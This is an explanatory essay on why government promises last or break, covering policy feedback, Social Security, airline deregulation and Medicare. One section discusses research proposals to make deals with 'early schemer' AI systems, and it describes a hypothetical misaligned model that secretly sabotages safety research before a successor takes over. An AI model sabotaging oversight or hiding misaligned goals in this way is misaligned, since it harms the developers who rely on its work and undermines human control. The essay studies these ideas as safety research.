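# Policy Feedback and the Durability of State Promises, Including Promises to AI Systems

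## What is a state promise, and why can a government break one?

A state promise is a commitment by a government, in law or policy, to give or allow something in the future. The standard example is a public pension, for which people pay taxes through their working lives and the state commits to paying them an income decades later. Other state promises include guaranteed prices for wind power, tax exemptions on savings and rights of residence for particular groups of migrants. Some promises last for generations, while others disappear after one election. Political scientists explain the difference mostly by politics. A promise tends to last when the people who gain from it vote, organise and attract sympathy, or when institutions make it hard to reverse.

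A small group of AI safety researchers has recently suggested that people might promise an AI system something in return for its cooperation. None of this theory was developed with such a beneficiary in mind. An AI system has no vote and no lobby, so if the political explanation is right, it is far from obvious that anyone would keep such a promise.

Durability means how long a policy keeps its substance, not just its place on the statute book, though scholars disagree about the definition. Some equate it with a law surviving in its original form, others with the political strength to resist cuts. *The Quest for Durability*, the opening chapter of a book on European climate policy, separates the means of a policy (a particular tax, subsidy or regulation) from its goals and from the outcomes its designers expected. A pension can keep its formula, agency and official purpose for thirty years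 and still stop keeping old people out of poverty. Judged only by whether it survived in its original form, that pension would count as a success. The chapter also notes that the field has no accepted minimum lifespan for a durable policy. Scholars often settle for one electoral cycle, which is a low bar for a promise that falls due in thirty years.

### Four ways a promise fails

The simplest way for a government to break a promise is to repeal it. The legislature removes the commitment on a known date, and it is usually clear who was responsible. A cut leaves the law in place but reduces what people get from it, through a lower rate, a tighter eligibility rule or an earlier end date. Climate policy has many examples of both. *The Quest for Durability* lists retrenchment in Canada, Australia, the United States, Spain and Germany, and describes sudden cutbacks that disrupted the spread of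 renewable energy.

Non-enforcement is harder for beneficiaries to see than a rule change, because the law and the amounts stay the same on paper but officials do not apply them. In *Understanding Institutional Weakness*, Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo (2019) treat non-compliance, which includes non-enforcement, as a separate kind of weakness from instability. Instability means that governments rewrite the rules unusually often. In their account, non-compliance occurs when state elites either choose not to enforce a rule or fail to get society to go along with it.

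Policy drift occurs when a policy loses its effect because lawmakers don't adjust it as conditions change. Inflation is the usual cause. If a hypothetical benefit is fixed at 100 a month and prices rise by 3% a year, then after twenty years the payment buys only what 55 bought at the start (100 divided by 1.03 to the power of 20). The beneficiaries lose nearly half of what they were promised, even though the legislature never voted to cut the benefit.

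Repealing a promise takes a majority, and so do most cuts. Non-enforcement requires only that some officials do nothing, and drift requires that the legislature do nothing.

### The commitment problem

Suppose a government wants private firms to build solar farms, but they will not build at the market price for electricity. The government therefore promises to buy their electricity at a higher, fixed price for twenty years. When the government announces the promise, it is useful to the government because firms would not build the solar farms without it.

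Five years later the solar farms have been built, and their owners cannot easily move them. Because sunlight is free, the owners will keep producing electricity even at a much lower price. The promise has achieved its purpose, so keeping it now only costs the government money. By then a different party may hold office, one that opposed the scheme, got no credit for it, and has other uses for the money.

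The firms can foresee this before they build, so the problem hurts even a government that fully intends to pay. Investors who expect a successor to break the promise will demand a higher price now or stay away. A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because the promiser will still want to keep it when it falls due, or will be forced to.

A government cannot use an ordinary statute to make a promise that later governments are unable to change. In Britain, no Parliament can pass laws that future Parliaments cannot change (UK Parliament, *Parliament's authority*). Adding a clause that forbids repeal does not help, because a later Parliament can overturn that clause as well (Institute for Government, *Constitutional entrenchment*, 2023).

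The United States has a written constitution that binds Congress, but one Congress's ordinary statutes do not bind the next. The US Supreme Court's *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) concerned a modest attempt by an earlier Congress to control later ones. A statute of 1871 provided that a new criminal law would not change penalties already incurred under an old one unless the new law expressly said so. In 2010 Congress reduced the minimum sentences for crack cocaine offences without expressly saying that the change applied to past offences. Corey Hill had sold 53 grams in 2007 and came up for sentencing in December 2010, when the old law meant at least ten years and the new law at least five. The Court applied the new minimums to offenders like him, partly because the Congress of 1871 could not dictate the wording a later Congress had to use. US law does not let legislatures bind their successors,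 though some American legal scholars have argued that it should.

Paying toward a promised benefit gives a person little extra legal protection. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court held that a worker's claim to Social Security, the American public pension, is unlike an annuity holder's claim. Congress had expressly reserved the right to alter, amend or repeal the program, and the Court thought that accrued property rights would deprive the program of the flexibility it needed. That argument is reasonable, since few people would want the legislature of 1935 to set today's budget, but the same flexibility gives beneficiaries reason to worry.

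### A test for keeping or breaking

Yet Social Security still pays. Legal power to break a promise does not settle whether a government will use it, and a simple test helps with that question. A government keeps a promise when the saving from breaking it is smaller than the cost of breaking it:

*saving < lost votes + organised opposition + public disapproval + procedural difficulty + damaged reputation*

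All the numbers below are invented. They describe the same pension, with the same saving from abolishing it, for two different groups of pensioners.

| | Large, organised group | Small, scattered group |
|---|---|---|
| Lost votes | 45 | 15 |
| Organised opposition | 30 | 10 |
| Public disapproval | 20 | 10 |
| Procedural difficulty | 15 | 15 |
| Damaged reputation | 10 | 10 |
| **Total cost of breaking** | **120** | **60** |
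| Saving from breaking | 100 | 100 |
| Result | Government keeps the promise | Government breaks the promise |

The legal text and the parliamentary procedure are the same in both columns. For the small group, the cost of abolition is 40 less than the saving, so anything meant to protect its pension has to raise that cost or reduce the saving by more than 40.

The units are political value as the people in office see it. Nobody can measure this properly, so the test can help organise an argument but can't produce forecasts. The five costs also overlap. A lobby matters partly because it moves votes, and anyone using the test should count that effect only once. Some ministers keep promises because they think it is right, and the test can account for this only by treating the saving as worth less to them.

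The test applies separately to each way of breaking a promise. Abolishing the large group's pension would gain the government 100 but lose it 120, so the government does not do it. Freezing the pension for three years might gain it 30 and, because few people notice a freeze, lose it only 10. A government that would never abolish the pension will therefore freeze it, and may do so again later.

A promise also has to pass the test every time a government reconsiders it. If a promise has a 95% chance of surviving each year, and the years are independent, its chance of surviving twenty years is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% a year, it is about 82%. (Real years are not independent, since a promise that has survived ten budgets has probably gained some protection.) Promises due far in the future therefore need a much larger margin than promises due next year.

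### Defenders and rules

The two broad kinds of explanation for why policies last correspond to different rows of the table. In the first, a policy lasts because people defend it, so a government that breaks it loses more votes and faces more opposition and disapproval. In the second, it lasts because the rules block change, which makes the policy procedurally harder to undo.

Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, make much the same distinction. They observe that courts and legal scholars have focused almost entirely on formal entrenchment, meaning the rules for elections, for enacting and repealing laws, and for amending constitutions. Politicians also protect their policies by functional means, such as passing measures that strengthen their allies or weaken their opponents. Political scientists study much of this as policy feedback, the effect of an existing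 policy on later politics. On the formal side, the central concept is the veto player, a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the existing policy.

A promise's defenders can only punish changes they notice. Rules that make a law hard to change protect against repeal but not against drift. These rules can make drift worse, since raising a benefit to match prices may have to meet the same requirements as abolishing it.

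### Why promise anything to an AI system?

In a deal with an AI system, people promise the system something in return for cooperation, such as revealing that its goals differ from theirs. Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris argued for such deals in *Making deals with early schemers*, published in June 2025 by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In this literature, a schemer is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides the fact.

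In their scenario, set in 2028, an AI company has automated its software engineering with a secretly misaligned model. Because the model is too weak to seize control, it mostly does its job, but it occasionally sabotages safety research undetected. Nine months later the company deploys a more capable successor, which is also misaligned and does take over. Stastny and his co-authors think that a deal with the earlier model might have prevented this. The model could have demonstrated its misalignment, stopped the sabotage and reported the security holes it had found. In exchange, people would have donated money to a foundation charged with furthering the model's interests.

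The earlier model might well accept, because it has less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control itself, better models will soon replace it, and those models may not share its goals. It can bargain with humans now, but not with a successor that does not exist yet.

*Making deals with early schemers* uses made-up odds to illustrate the possible gain from a deal. If the early AI cooperates, humans end up in control 90% of the time and later AIs 10%. If it sabotages, humans end up in control 50% of the time, later AIs 49%, and the early AI 1%. Suppose the early AI cares only about its expected share of the future, and people offer it a fraction of whatever they control in return for cooperating. If it trusts them completely, any offer above about 1.1% is better for it than sabotage, since 90% of 1.1% is roughly 1%. People come out ahead as long as they give away less than about 44%,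 since 90% of the remaining 56% is about 50%. An offer the AI fully trusts would therefore benefit both sides anywhere between about 1.1% and 44%.

If the AI thinks there is only a 10% chance that people will pay, its minimum price rises to about 11%. At a 2.5% chance the price reaches 44%, and below a 2.5% chance no deal is possible. It is encouraging that even weak trust is enough on these odds, but the odds are illustrative, and a smaller gain from cooperation would require more trust. Raising the offer can only partly make up for low trust because, as Redwood Research notes, an implausibly high offer may be less believable.

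The proposal identifies credible commitment as the central bottleneck, and the solar farm example shows why. An AI that reveals its misalignment gives humans the information they wanted before it is paid, and it cannot take that information back. Most of the money stays in escrow until society has stabilised and people can check whether the AI kept its side of the deal. By then, other people may be in charge.

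The AI is also in a weaker position than the solar investor. It is not a legal person, so it cannot sue. The foundation is partly a way around this, since its trustees could make contracts on the AI's behalf. By default, the AI will not remember the negotiation, while the humans will. It may also doubt that the offer is real. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes AI systems as epistemically very vulnerable because humans control so much of what they can know. Developers routinely put models in simulated situations to see how they behave, and a fake deal would be a good way to get a misaligned model to confess. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, makes this point in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* and expects AI systems to be wary of offers as a result.

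Stastny and his co-authors are tentatively optimistic that people can overcome the problem. A later article, *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, is more optimistic about credibility but more concerned about other barriers, such as whether there will be enough to gain from a deal. It mainly suggests payments that are quick, irreversible and easy for the AI to verify. In a small precedent, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic offered the model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. According to Transformer, the model took the offer more than 75% of the time and the researchers donated $4,000. However, the money affected its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objection to Fish directly. The precedent is also limited because the people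 who made the promise paid it themselves, soon afterwards and from a modest budget.

Immediate payment avoids the commitment problem because nobody is left owing anything, but it suits only an AI that wants something it can use at once. An AI that is given money to keep still needs somebody to stop others from taking it, and *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that without legal personhood, reneging on an AI has unusually few consequences. An AI that wants a stake in the long-run future needs a promise that no company has the authority to make. A state is the natural promiser in both cases, although the article describes greater government involvement as intractable for now.

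## How does a policy create its own defenders?

When a legislature first enacts a pension, nobody receives it yet, and the people who will depend on it are not organised or used to voting on the issue. Forty years later, the pension may be almost impossible to cut. The usual explanation is policy feedback, which explains where the lost votes and organised opposition in the previous section's test come from.

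### From Schattschneider to Pierson

In a 1935 book about tariffs, the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "new policies create a new politics". Most of his colleagues studied the reverse, how elections, parties and lobbies produce policy. When a government taxes imported steel, some domestic steelmakers earn profits they would lose if the tariff were repealed, so they have both a reason to lobby for it and the money to do so. Some of these firms may exist only because of the tariff.

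Political scientists were slow to follow this up. In the 1960s and 1970s Theodore Lowi and James Q. Wilson sorted policies into a few types and argued that each type produces its own pattern of conflict. Hugh Heclo, who studied the British and Swedish welfare states, argued in 1974 that officials mostly respond to new problems by adapting policies they already run. Theda Skocpol and her collaborators brought the term "policy feedback" into use in the late 1980s. In *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers* (1992), Skocpol described how a policy affects later politics by changing the goals and capabilities of social groups and by changing what the state can administer.

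In *When Effect Becomes Cause*, Pierson (1993) reviewed Skocpol's book and three others and complained that "policy feedback" had become a label for many different claims, some of them incompatible. He rejected Lowi and Wilson's approach because a single policy has many politically important features and its effects depend on the parties and institutions around it. He instead described two mechanisms and asked how each affects officials, organised groups and the general public.

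A policy may work through a resource and incentive mechanism, by giving people money, free time, staff or access to ministers, or by making some choices more rewarding than others. It may also work through an interpretive mechanism, by affecting what people know and how they understand it, such as whether they notice a benefit and whom they credit for it.

| | Officials | Organised groups | General public |
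|---|---|---|---|
| Resources and incentives | Trained staff and administrative machinery | Benefits worth defending, openings for organisers, funding, access to decision-makers | Commitments that are costly to reverse |
| Information and interpretation | Lessons from earlier policies | Lessons from earlier policies, and how easily members can see a policy's effects | Whether people see an effect and trace it to the government |

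Weir and Skocpol's comparison of Sweden and Britain in the Great Depression shows the effect on officials. Sweden already had an administration for public works, which it could expand to create jobs. Britain had offices that paid unemployment insurance, which were much better suited to paying more unemployment benefit. Officials also learn from earlier policies, and Heclo found that once a country had social insurance, its officials came to treat insurance as the natural answer to other risks. They can learn negative lessons too. Reformers in both Britain and Sweden began by wanting to replace the hated poor law.

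Pierson was more sceptical about officials than about groups or the public. He thought the evidence that policies build state capacity was the weakest in the field, partly because scholars were vague about which capacities matter. Claims about learning have a different problem, because people disagree about what the lesson was. Americans still disagreed bitterly about the lessons of the Vietnam War and the anti-poverty programmes of the 1960s.

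Organised groups have trouble recruiting. A pensioner gains from a successful pension lobby whether or not she pays its membership fee, so she may choose not to pay. Organisations get around this with selective incentives, which are private benefits that only members receive, and governments sometimes supply these. In Sweden, the government let trade unions run the unemployment insurance funds, which gave workers a strong reason to join. Bo Rothstein found that union membership in countries with this system rose quickly and settled at a higher level than elsewhere.

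Policies can organise opponents in the same way. In the early 1970s the US Congress passed regulatory laws that applied to many industries at once. Executives in different industries discovered common interests and founded or revived organisations such as the Business Roundtable to pursue them.

Members of the public make long-term decisions in response to a policy, which makes the policy expensive to reverse. Pierson called this lock-in. After the Second World War, American housing and transport policy encouraged people to live, work and shop in the suburbs. Later governments that wanted to save energy or desegregate schools had to work around the houses and roads already built.

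Interpretive effects depend on two conditions that Pierson took from Douglas Arnold. Voters must notice an outcome, and they must be able to trace it to a government action and to somebody they can reward or blame. A steelmaker sees a direct link between a tariff and its profits. A family that pays slightly more for a car because of the tariff will almost never connect the price with trade policy, so its loss has little political effect.

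Politicians can design policies with this in mind. They prefer benefits that arrive early and costs that arrive late, because a long delay makes a cost harder to trace to the policy. Some benefits go almost unnoticed. Suzanne Mettler found that Americans who receive tax credits for childcare or college tuition do not recognise them as government benefits.

Pierson was careful not to overstate the evidence. The examples were persuasive, but nobody knew how often these effects occurred or under what conditions.

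### Civil War pensions

After the American Civil War (1861–1865), the federal government paid pensions to veterans of the Union (northern) army, and Congress then made the terms more generous. According to Skocpol, veterans became a self-conscious and organised political force after these early improvements. The order matters because if the veterans had organised first, their lobbying could explain the pensions without policy feedback.

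The Grand Army of the Republic, the largest veterans' organisation, gained members as pensions expanded. As it grew, its leaders took a keener interest in pension law and set up a Pensions Committee in Washington, which lobbied Congress and the agency that ran the scheme. Better pensions brought in more members, who supported further lobbying.

That agency, the Bureau of Pensions, became one of the largest and most active in the federal government. As it grew, its officials became a second group of defenders of the scheme, and they too favoured expansion. In Pierson's terms, the pensions had by then affected both organised groups and officials, mainly through resources and incentives.

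The interpretive effects worked in the opposite direction. Politicians used pensions as patronage in return for party support, and middle-class reformers came to regard the scheme as a scandal. They remembered this example when they later considered whether the federal government should provide social benefits more widely. Skocpol argues that it helped to delay general old-age pensions until the New Deal of the 1930s.

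Civil War pensions had another weakness as a model. The war produced only one generation of Union veterans, so the pensions' core constituency was bound to die out, whereas an old-age pension gains new beneficiaries every year.

### Social Security

Congress created Social Security in 1935. It had few recipients in its early years and therefore few defenders among the public. During the Second World War it faced strong opposition from inside and outside the government, and its defenders were mostly its own administrators. After the war, as Martha Derthick documented, these officials set much of the agenda for the advisory councils that reviewed the programme and lobbied Congress and successive presidents to expand it. They also pressed for Medicare, the public health insurance for older people that Congress passed in 1965.

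The pension's financing also protected it. Since 1939 the programme has been pay-as-you-go, meaning contributions from today's workers pay today's pensioners. This makes it very hard to replace with private savings. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of workers pays 10% of its wages to support its parents. If the government moved to private accounts, one generation would have to save 10% for itself while still paying 10% to support its parents, who have already retired and cannot start saving now. That generation would pay 20% in total, and only its children would go back to 10%.

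While votes and lobbies make the promise politically harder to break, this "double payment" problem reduces how much a government can save by breaking it, at least for the first few decades, which are the only ones a politician in office is likely to care about.

Pierson supported the point by comparing Ronald Reagan, who could not privatise Social Security, with Margaret Thatcher, who achieved a large shift towards private pensions in Britain. Because Conservative and Labour governments had alternated through the 1960s and 1970s, Britain never developed a mature earnings-related scheme, so the double payment there was much smaller. The comparison is helpful, but it covers only two countries, and they differ in other ways. For example, a British prime minister with a majority faces far fewer veto players than an American president does.

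Recipients became politically important later. *Policy Makes Mass Politics* (Campbell, 2012) reviews research on how policy feedback affects the public, including Campbell's own earlier work on older Americans, who went from the least politically active age group to the most active. She gives three reasons for the change. Social Security gave older people money and, by making retirement affordable, free time. It visibly tied their income to the government, which gave them reason to follow politics and to feel that politicians should listen to them. It also gave them a shared identity as recipients, so parties and interest groups knew whom to mobilise. On average, older people get more than half of their income from Social Security, and the poorest two-fifths get nearly all of theirs from it.

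AARP, the main American organisation for older people, grew alongside the programme. Before 1965 it attracted members by selling health insurance when older people had inadequate cover. Medicare then left gaps in coverage, and AARP sold policies to fill them. Incomplete government provision thus gave people a selective incentive to join. Pierson notes that no other country has as strong an elderly lobby. Other rich countries also have large, long-lived public pensions, so such a lobby is probably helpful but not necessary for pensions to last.

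All these defenders were in place by the 1980s. When politicians proposed cuts to Social Security and Medicare in that decade and the next, older people sent surges of letters to their representatives. No other age group did so, and Campbell credits the letters with helping to defeat the cuts.

Franklin Roosevelt deliberately used worker contributions to create defenders for Social Security. He expected that workers who had paid in would feel they had earned their pensions, which would make the programme impossible to dismantle. His calculation has held up even though the Supreme Court ruled in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that workers have no accrued property right to benefits, because it depended on what contributors believed they were owed rather than on what a court would enforce.

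### Five kinds of feedback

Later scholars have extended Pierson's two mechanisms into a list of five. Each of them can also work in reverse and weaken a policy.

Economic returns arise as people and firms invest in the current arrangement, learn to use it and coordinate around it, which makes switching more expensive over time. The side of the road a country drives on is a clear example. Most countries could have chosen either side at the start, but changing now would mean rebuilding junctions and retraining every driver.

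Sociopolitical mechanisms help a policy last through groups that gain from it and can defend it, and through broader support among voters and parties. In countries that restricted imports to build up their own industry, the protected firms and their workers had the most to lose if the restrictions ended.

Interpretive mechanisms change what people consider normal or deserved. For example, surveys in France, Germany and the Netherlands showed that support for smoking bans rose after they took effect.

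Fiscal mechanisms concern how a government pays for a policy. If a country earmarks its fuel tax for roads, road spending does not compete with schools and hospitals for money each year, and budget officials have less reason to review it. The protection lasts only as long as the revenue does. Electric and fuel-efficient vehicles reduce fuel tax income, and shortfalls in Social Security's dedicated fund helped prompt changes to the programme in 1977 and 1983.

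State-capacity mechanisms work through the people who run a policy, who can defend or neglect it. Jake Haselswerdt found that old tax breaks in the United States are easier to eliminate than old spending programmes, and suggested that staffing is part of the reason. An old spending programme tends to have a large staff with allies in Congress, while a tax break depends on Treasury officials, who generally dislike tax breaks.

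### Do benefits make people more politically active?

Most of the statistical research has focused on one link in this chain, from receiving a benefit to taking part in politics. Voting is especially easy to measure because governments record who voted. But turnout is fairly indirect evidence of a policy's durability, because people can vote more often without voting to protect the benefit.

The research on Social Security is observational, meaning that it compares existing groups of people. Richer people do more of most kinds of political activity than poorer people, but poorer pensioners, who depend most on Social Security, are more likely than richer ones to vote, contact officials or give money with the programme in mind. This is more convincing evidence of the programme's influence than high turnout among older people, because general differences between rich and poor would produce the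 opposite pattern. The programme itself is therefore the most likely cause.

The GI Bill of 1944 paid for American veterans to go to college, and Mettler found that those who used the education benefits became more active in civic and political life. Part of this was a resource effect, since education makes people more likely to participate. Veterans also felt they owed something to a society that had given them an unexpected opportunity, which Mettler called reciprocity. Campbell's 2012 review places the largest effect among veterans from poorer backgrounds who would probably not have gone to college otherwise, while later accounts place it among middle-income families.

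The most rigorous evidence comes from Oregon. In 2008 the state held a lottery that gave uninsured adults on low incomes the chance to apply for Medicaid, a public health insurance program. *The Impact of Medicaid Expansion on Voter Participation* (Baicker and Finkelstein, 2019) combined the lottery data with the state's voting records. Chance decided who won, so winners and losers should have been alike on average in every other respect, including their interest in politics.

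Medicaid raised turnout in the November 2008 presidential election by about 7%. This increase is proportional, so if 30 in every 100 people would have voted without Medicaid, about 32 voted with it. The effect was larger among men (18%) and in Democratic counties (10%). Baicker and Finkelstein found no evidence of higher turnout in later elections, through the November 2010 midterms.

The Oregon result gives little support to the idea that health insurance creates a lasting bloc of defenders. The increase in voting may not have come from the insurance itself. Baicker and Finkelstein found suggestive evidence that it came from people newly registering to vote rather than from higher turnout among those already registered. American agencies that help people get health insurance may also offer to register them as voters. If this explains the result, part of the increase came from the offer to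 register, and a state could get a similar effect by handing out registration forms.

Studies of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 have found mixed effects on voter turnout. Two studies compared states that expanded Medicaid under the law with states that did not, and found modest increases. One of them, by Haselswerdt, found increases among both Democrats who approved of the law and Republicans who opposed it, so a benefit can mobilize its opponents as well as its supporters. Charles Courtemanche and colleagues examined all the law's main coverage provisions together and found a small increase that was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

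Results from a randomised rollout in Mexico were more encouraging. The government introduced a cash transfer for poor families in randomly selected villages, and Ana De La O found that villages with longer exposure to the programme had higher turnout and more support for the incumbent party. People may notice a cash payment more easily than an insurance card.

Policies change attitudes less easily than behaviour. In 2003 Congress added a prescription drug benefit to Medicare and delivered it through private insurers. Kimberly Morgan and Campbell compared older people who enrolled with those who did not, before and after the change, and found no shift in their views on private provision, Medicare funding or the government's responsibility for health insurance. Perhaps more surprisingly, Joe Soss and Sanford Schram found that the American welfare reform of 1996 did not make people warmer towards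 the programme, its recipients or the Democrats, whose president had signed it, even though the public supported the work requirements and time limits it introduced. Campbell suggests that attitudes come largely from upbringing, party and group loyalty, and that many people may not have known that the policy had changed.

### Why observational studies may overstate the effect

People who receive a benefit usually differ from people who do not, and those differences, rather than the benefit, may explain why their politics differ. Imagine 1,000 veterans, half of them ambitious. Ambitious veterans vote at a rate of 70% and the others at 40%, whatever the government does. Suppose 80% of the ambitious veterans use an education benefit, but only 20% of the others do. The 500 users include 400 ambitious veterans and 100 others, so 64% of them vote. The 500 non-users include 100 ambitious veterans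 and 400 others, so 46% of them vote. Users vote at a rate 18 points higher even though the benefit has no effect on voting.

Researchers try to remove such differences by adjusting for factors such as income and education, but they can only adjust for what they have measured, and they rarely measure ambition. Campbell's review adds that some groups are too different for any adjustment to work, since very few Social Security recipients resemble the young families who receive welfare payments. It also notes that research on a benefit people used long ago often relies on their memory of past behaviour, which is unreliable.

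As Social Security grew over the decades, each new generation of pensioners was also better educated than the last, and education raises political participation. Causation may also run the other way, because politicians are generous to groups that already vote or that the public already likes. Researchers have also chosen to study large and famous programmes, so a programme that created no defenders and disappeared is less likely to have been studied.

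The Oregon figure, though, captures only part of policy feedback. A lottery measures the difference between winners and losers. If an organisation like AARP forms around a programme, it campaigns for everyone eligible, so its work does not show up as a difference between the two groups. The Oregon results also cover only about two years, while Social Security took decades to acquire its defenders. Experiments are good at measuring how a benefit changes one person's behaviour soon afterwards, but they miss most of what Skocpol and Pierson described.

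### What beneficiaries have to be able to do

For beneficiaries to defend a promise as a group, they must notice the benefit, credit the government with it, organise, and reward or punish politicians.

People find it harder to notice a promise that falls due in the future, because they have not yet received anything. Sending them statements of what they are due can partly remedy this at low cost. People who received statements of their future Social Security pensions knew more about the programme and had more confidence in it than people who did not, even after researchers allowed for other differences between the groups.

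People can credit a benefit to the wrong source. The Affordable Care Act let young adults stay on their parents' health insurance until age 26. This was popular and many families used it, but it did not raise voter turnout among young people. The plans were private and the parents paid for them, so the government's role was easy to overlook.

To organise, people must be able to find each other and remain in the group long enough to see a campaign through. Dairy farmers share a trade and talk to one another, as Pierson observes, while people who lose disability payments usually have no such network. Most students and unemployed people have graduated or found work by the time a campaign succeeds. The benefit also has to be worth the effort. American law gives many workers twelve weeks of family and medical leave, but the leave is unpaid, few can afford to take it, and no constituency has formed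 to expand it.

People usually reward or punish politicians by voting, but they also write letters, donate and work on campaigns. All of these take money, time and confidence, so a meagre or humiliating benefit may leave its recipients no better able to defend it.

The five mechanisms do not demand these abilities equally:

| Mechanism | What beneficiaries must do | Who else can provide the protection |
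|---|---|---|
| Sociopolitical | Notice, credit, organise, and reward or punish | Third-party allies |
| Interpretive | Notice and credit the government, or at least appear deserving | Voters who approve of the policy |
| Economic returns | Little, if others have arranged their lives around the policy | Workers, firms and households facing the cost of change |
| Fiscal | Little, once the revenue is earmarked | Whoever pays the dedicated tax |
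| State capacity | Little | Officials and paid providers |

Social Security's administrators protected it before it had a strong constituency, and the double payment would fall on workers, not pensioners. Medicaid's recipients are poor, but state governors have become important allies of the programme. A beneficiary with little ability to act politically can therefore have defenders, but those defenders have their own interests. American doctors, for example, have often accepted public health insurance that pays them but opposed extending it where they expected to lose income or autonomy.

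## Why do some reforms last while others are undone?

When a government opens a protected industry to competition, the firms in it know exactly what they are losing, while each customer saves a little money and hardly notices. Some of these reforms have lasted for decades despite having no obvious defenders, so durability does not always depend on grateful beneficiaries.

The American political scientist Eric Patashnik tried to explain which reforms last in *Reforms at Risk* (2008). He followed six general-interest reforms, which aim to help the public at large, usually without a powerful interest group behind them and often with one against them. The six were the tax reform of 1986, the farm law of 1996, airline deregulation, emissions trading, new rules for government purchasing in the 1990s, and an expansion of Medicare that Congress passed in 1988 and repealed the next year.

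Patashnik argues that a reform remains vulnerable after it is enacted, because the legislators who voted for it eventually leave office and the groups that lost can try again. A reform is more likely to last if it breaks up the network of interests that ran the old policy, changes the institutions through which those interests got their way, and leads firms and citizens to invest on the assumption that it will stay. Political scientists call such a network a policy subsystem, and it typically consists of an agency, the congressional committees that oversee it, and the industry it regulates or pays.

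### How investment protects a policy

Sunk money can protect a policy, as Patashnik says, but it can also tempt a government to break its promise, as in the solar farm example. Suppose a reform leads firms to build assets that are worth 100 while the reform lasts and 40 if the government reverses it. Reversal would cost the firms 60, so they have good reason to lobby against it. If they earn their money from a subsidy, reversal would also save the government money, which gives it a reason to reverse the reform despite the lobbying. If they earn it from customers, reversal wouldn't save the government a subsidy, so their lobbying is a clear gain for the policy.

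Firms also invest only if they think the reform is likely enough to last. Suppose an investment earns 50 if the reform survives and loses 100 if it does not. It is worth making only if the chance of survival is above two-thirds. Firms that put the chance at 60% don't invest, so the reform gains no defenders from them. Firms that put it at 75% do invest, which gives them a reason to defend the reform and makes it more likely to survive. Two identical laws could therefore end differently because investors started with slightly different estimates.

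Patashnik and the historian Julian Zelizer make a related point about narrow votes in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013). When a law barely passes, people doubt that the government will stick with it, and they put off the changes that would make it work. (Opponents can read a narrow vote too, of course, and may not bother to adapt if they expect to win next time.)

### Airlines and acid rain

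From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. This suited the established airlines, which faced little competition. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out these controls. Passengers got lower fares, and new airlines gained the right to compete.

The law also required the board to close, which it did at the end of 1984. Patashnik and Zelizer regard this kind of dismantling as the most robust institutional change a reformer can make. An industry that dislikes a reform normally asks the agency it knows for exceptions. After 1984 the airlines had no such agency and would have had to persuade Congress to create a new one.

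After deregulation, the airlines were less likely to agree that they wanted regulation back. Most of the large airlines had opposed the reform, but they then rebuilt their networks around hub airports and bought aircraft and leased gates to fit those networks. Newer airlines existed only because of the reform. Among the older airlines, Braniff went bankrupt in 1982, and Eastern and Pan Am stopped flying in 1991. These failures gave opponents arguments for bringing back regulation, but Congress never restored control of fares and routes.

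The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 introduced emissions trading for sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Congress capped the total that power stations could emit and gave their owners allowances that each covered one ton. Owners who could cut emissions cheaply could sell spare allowances to those who could not. People downwind got cleaner air, a typical diffuse benefit.

Power companies invested heavily once trading started in 1995. Some fitted equipment to remove sulphur, and others switched to low-sulphur coal. Many also saved allowances for later years, and these would become worthless if the government abandoned the scheme. By the time *Reforms at Risk* came out, emissions trading was a standard example of a reform that had lasted.

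### Tax reform and farm subsidies

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top income tax rate from 50% to 28% and removed many tax breaks to pay for the cut. The winners were taxpayers who had few tax breaks to lose. But Congress did not change its procedures for passing tax bills, so a lobbyist who lost a tax break in 1986 could ask the same committees for a new one the next year.

George H. W. Bush had been vice president when the reform passed, but as president he pushed for new tax breaks for business. Congress raised the top rate to 31% in 1990 and to 39.6% in 1993, and the tax code filled up with special provisions again. Taxpayers did not have to build or buy anything to get the lower rate, so few had made investments that depended on the reform. Some of the reform did last, since the top rate has never gone back to 50%.

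The 1996 farm law tried to loosen a system that dated from the 1930s. The government had paid growers of crops such as wheat, maize and cotton more when prices fell, and had required many of them to leave some land idle. The new law ended the idling requirement and replaced the price-linked subsidies with fixed payments that would shrink until 2002. Taxpayers stood to gain in the long run, while farmers gained immediately because they received the fixed payments even though prices were high in 1996.

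Prices then fell, and Congress passed emergency payments every year from 1998 to 2001. Its 2002 farm law brought back subsidies that rise when prices fall. The agriculture committees, the farm lobbies and the Department of Agriculture had carried on as before, and Congress had suspended the farm laws of 1938 and 1949 rather than repealing them.

Farmers had used their freedom to choose what to plant, and Congress did not bring back the annual requirement to idle land. The farm law is therefore a useful case for Patashnik, because farmers kept the planting freedom they had organised their work around, even though Congress did not keep refusing them money.

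### The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act

Medicare paid for hospital stays only up to a limit. According to *Medicare Catastrophic Act* (1989), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, a patient who spent 150 days in hospital in 1989 would have owed $21,560 under the old rules, plus the full cost of any further days. The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 replaced these charges with a single payment of $560 a year. It also capped what patients paid towards doctors' bills and added cover for prescription drugs.

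The House passed the law by 328 votes to 72 and the Senate by 86 to 11, and Ronald Reagan signed it on 1 July 1988. He had insisted that it not add to the deficit, so Congress made Medicare enrollees pay for all of it.

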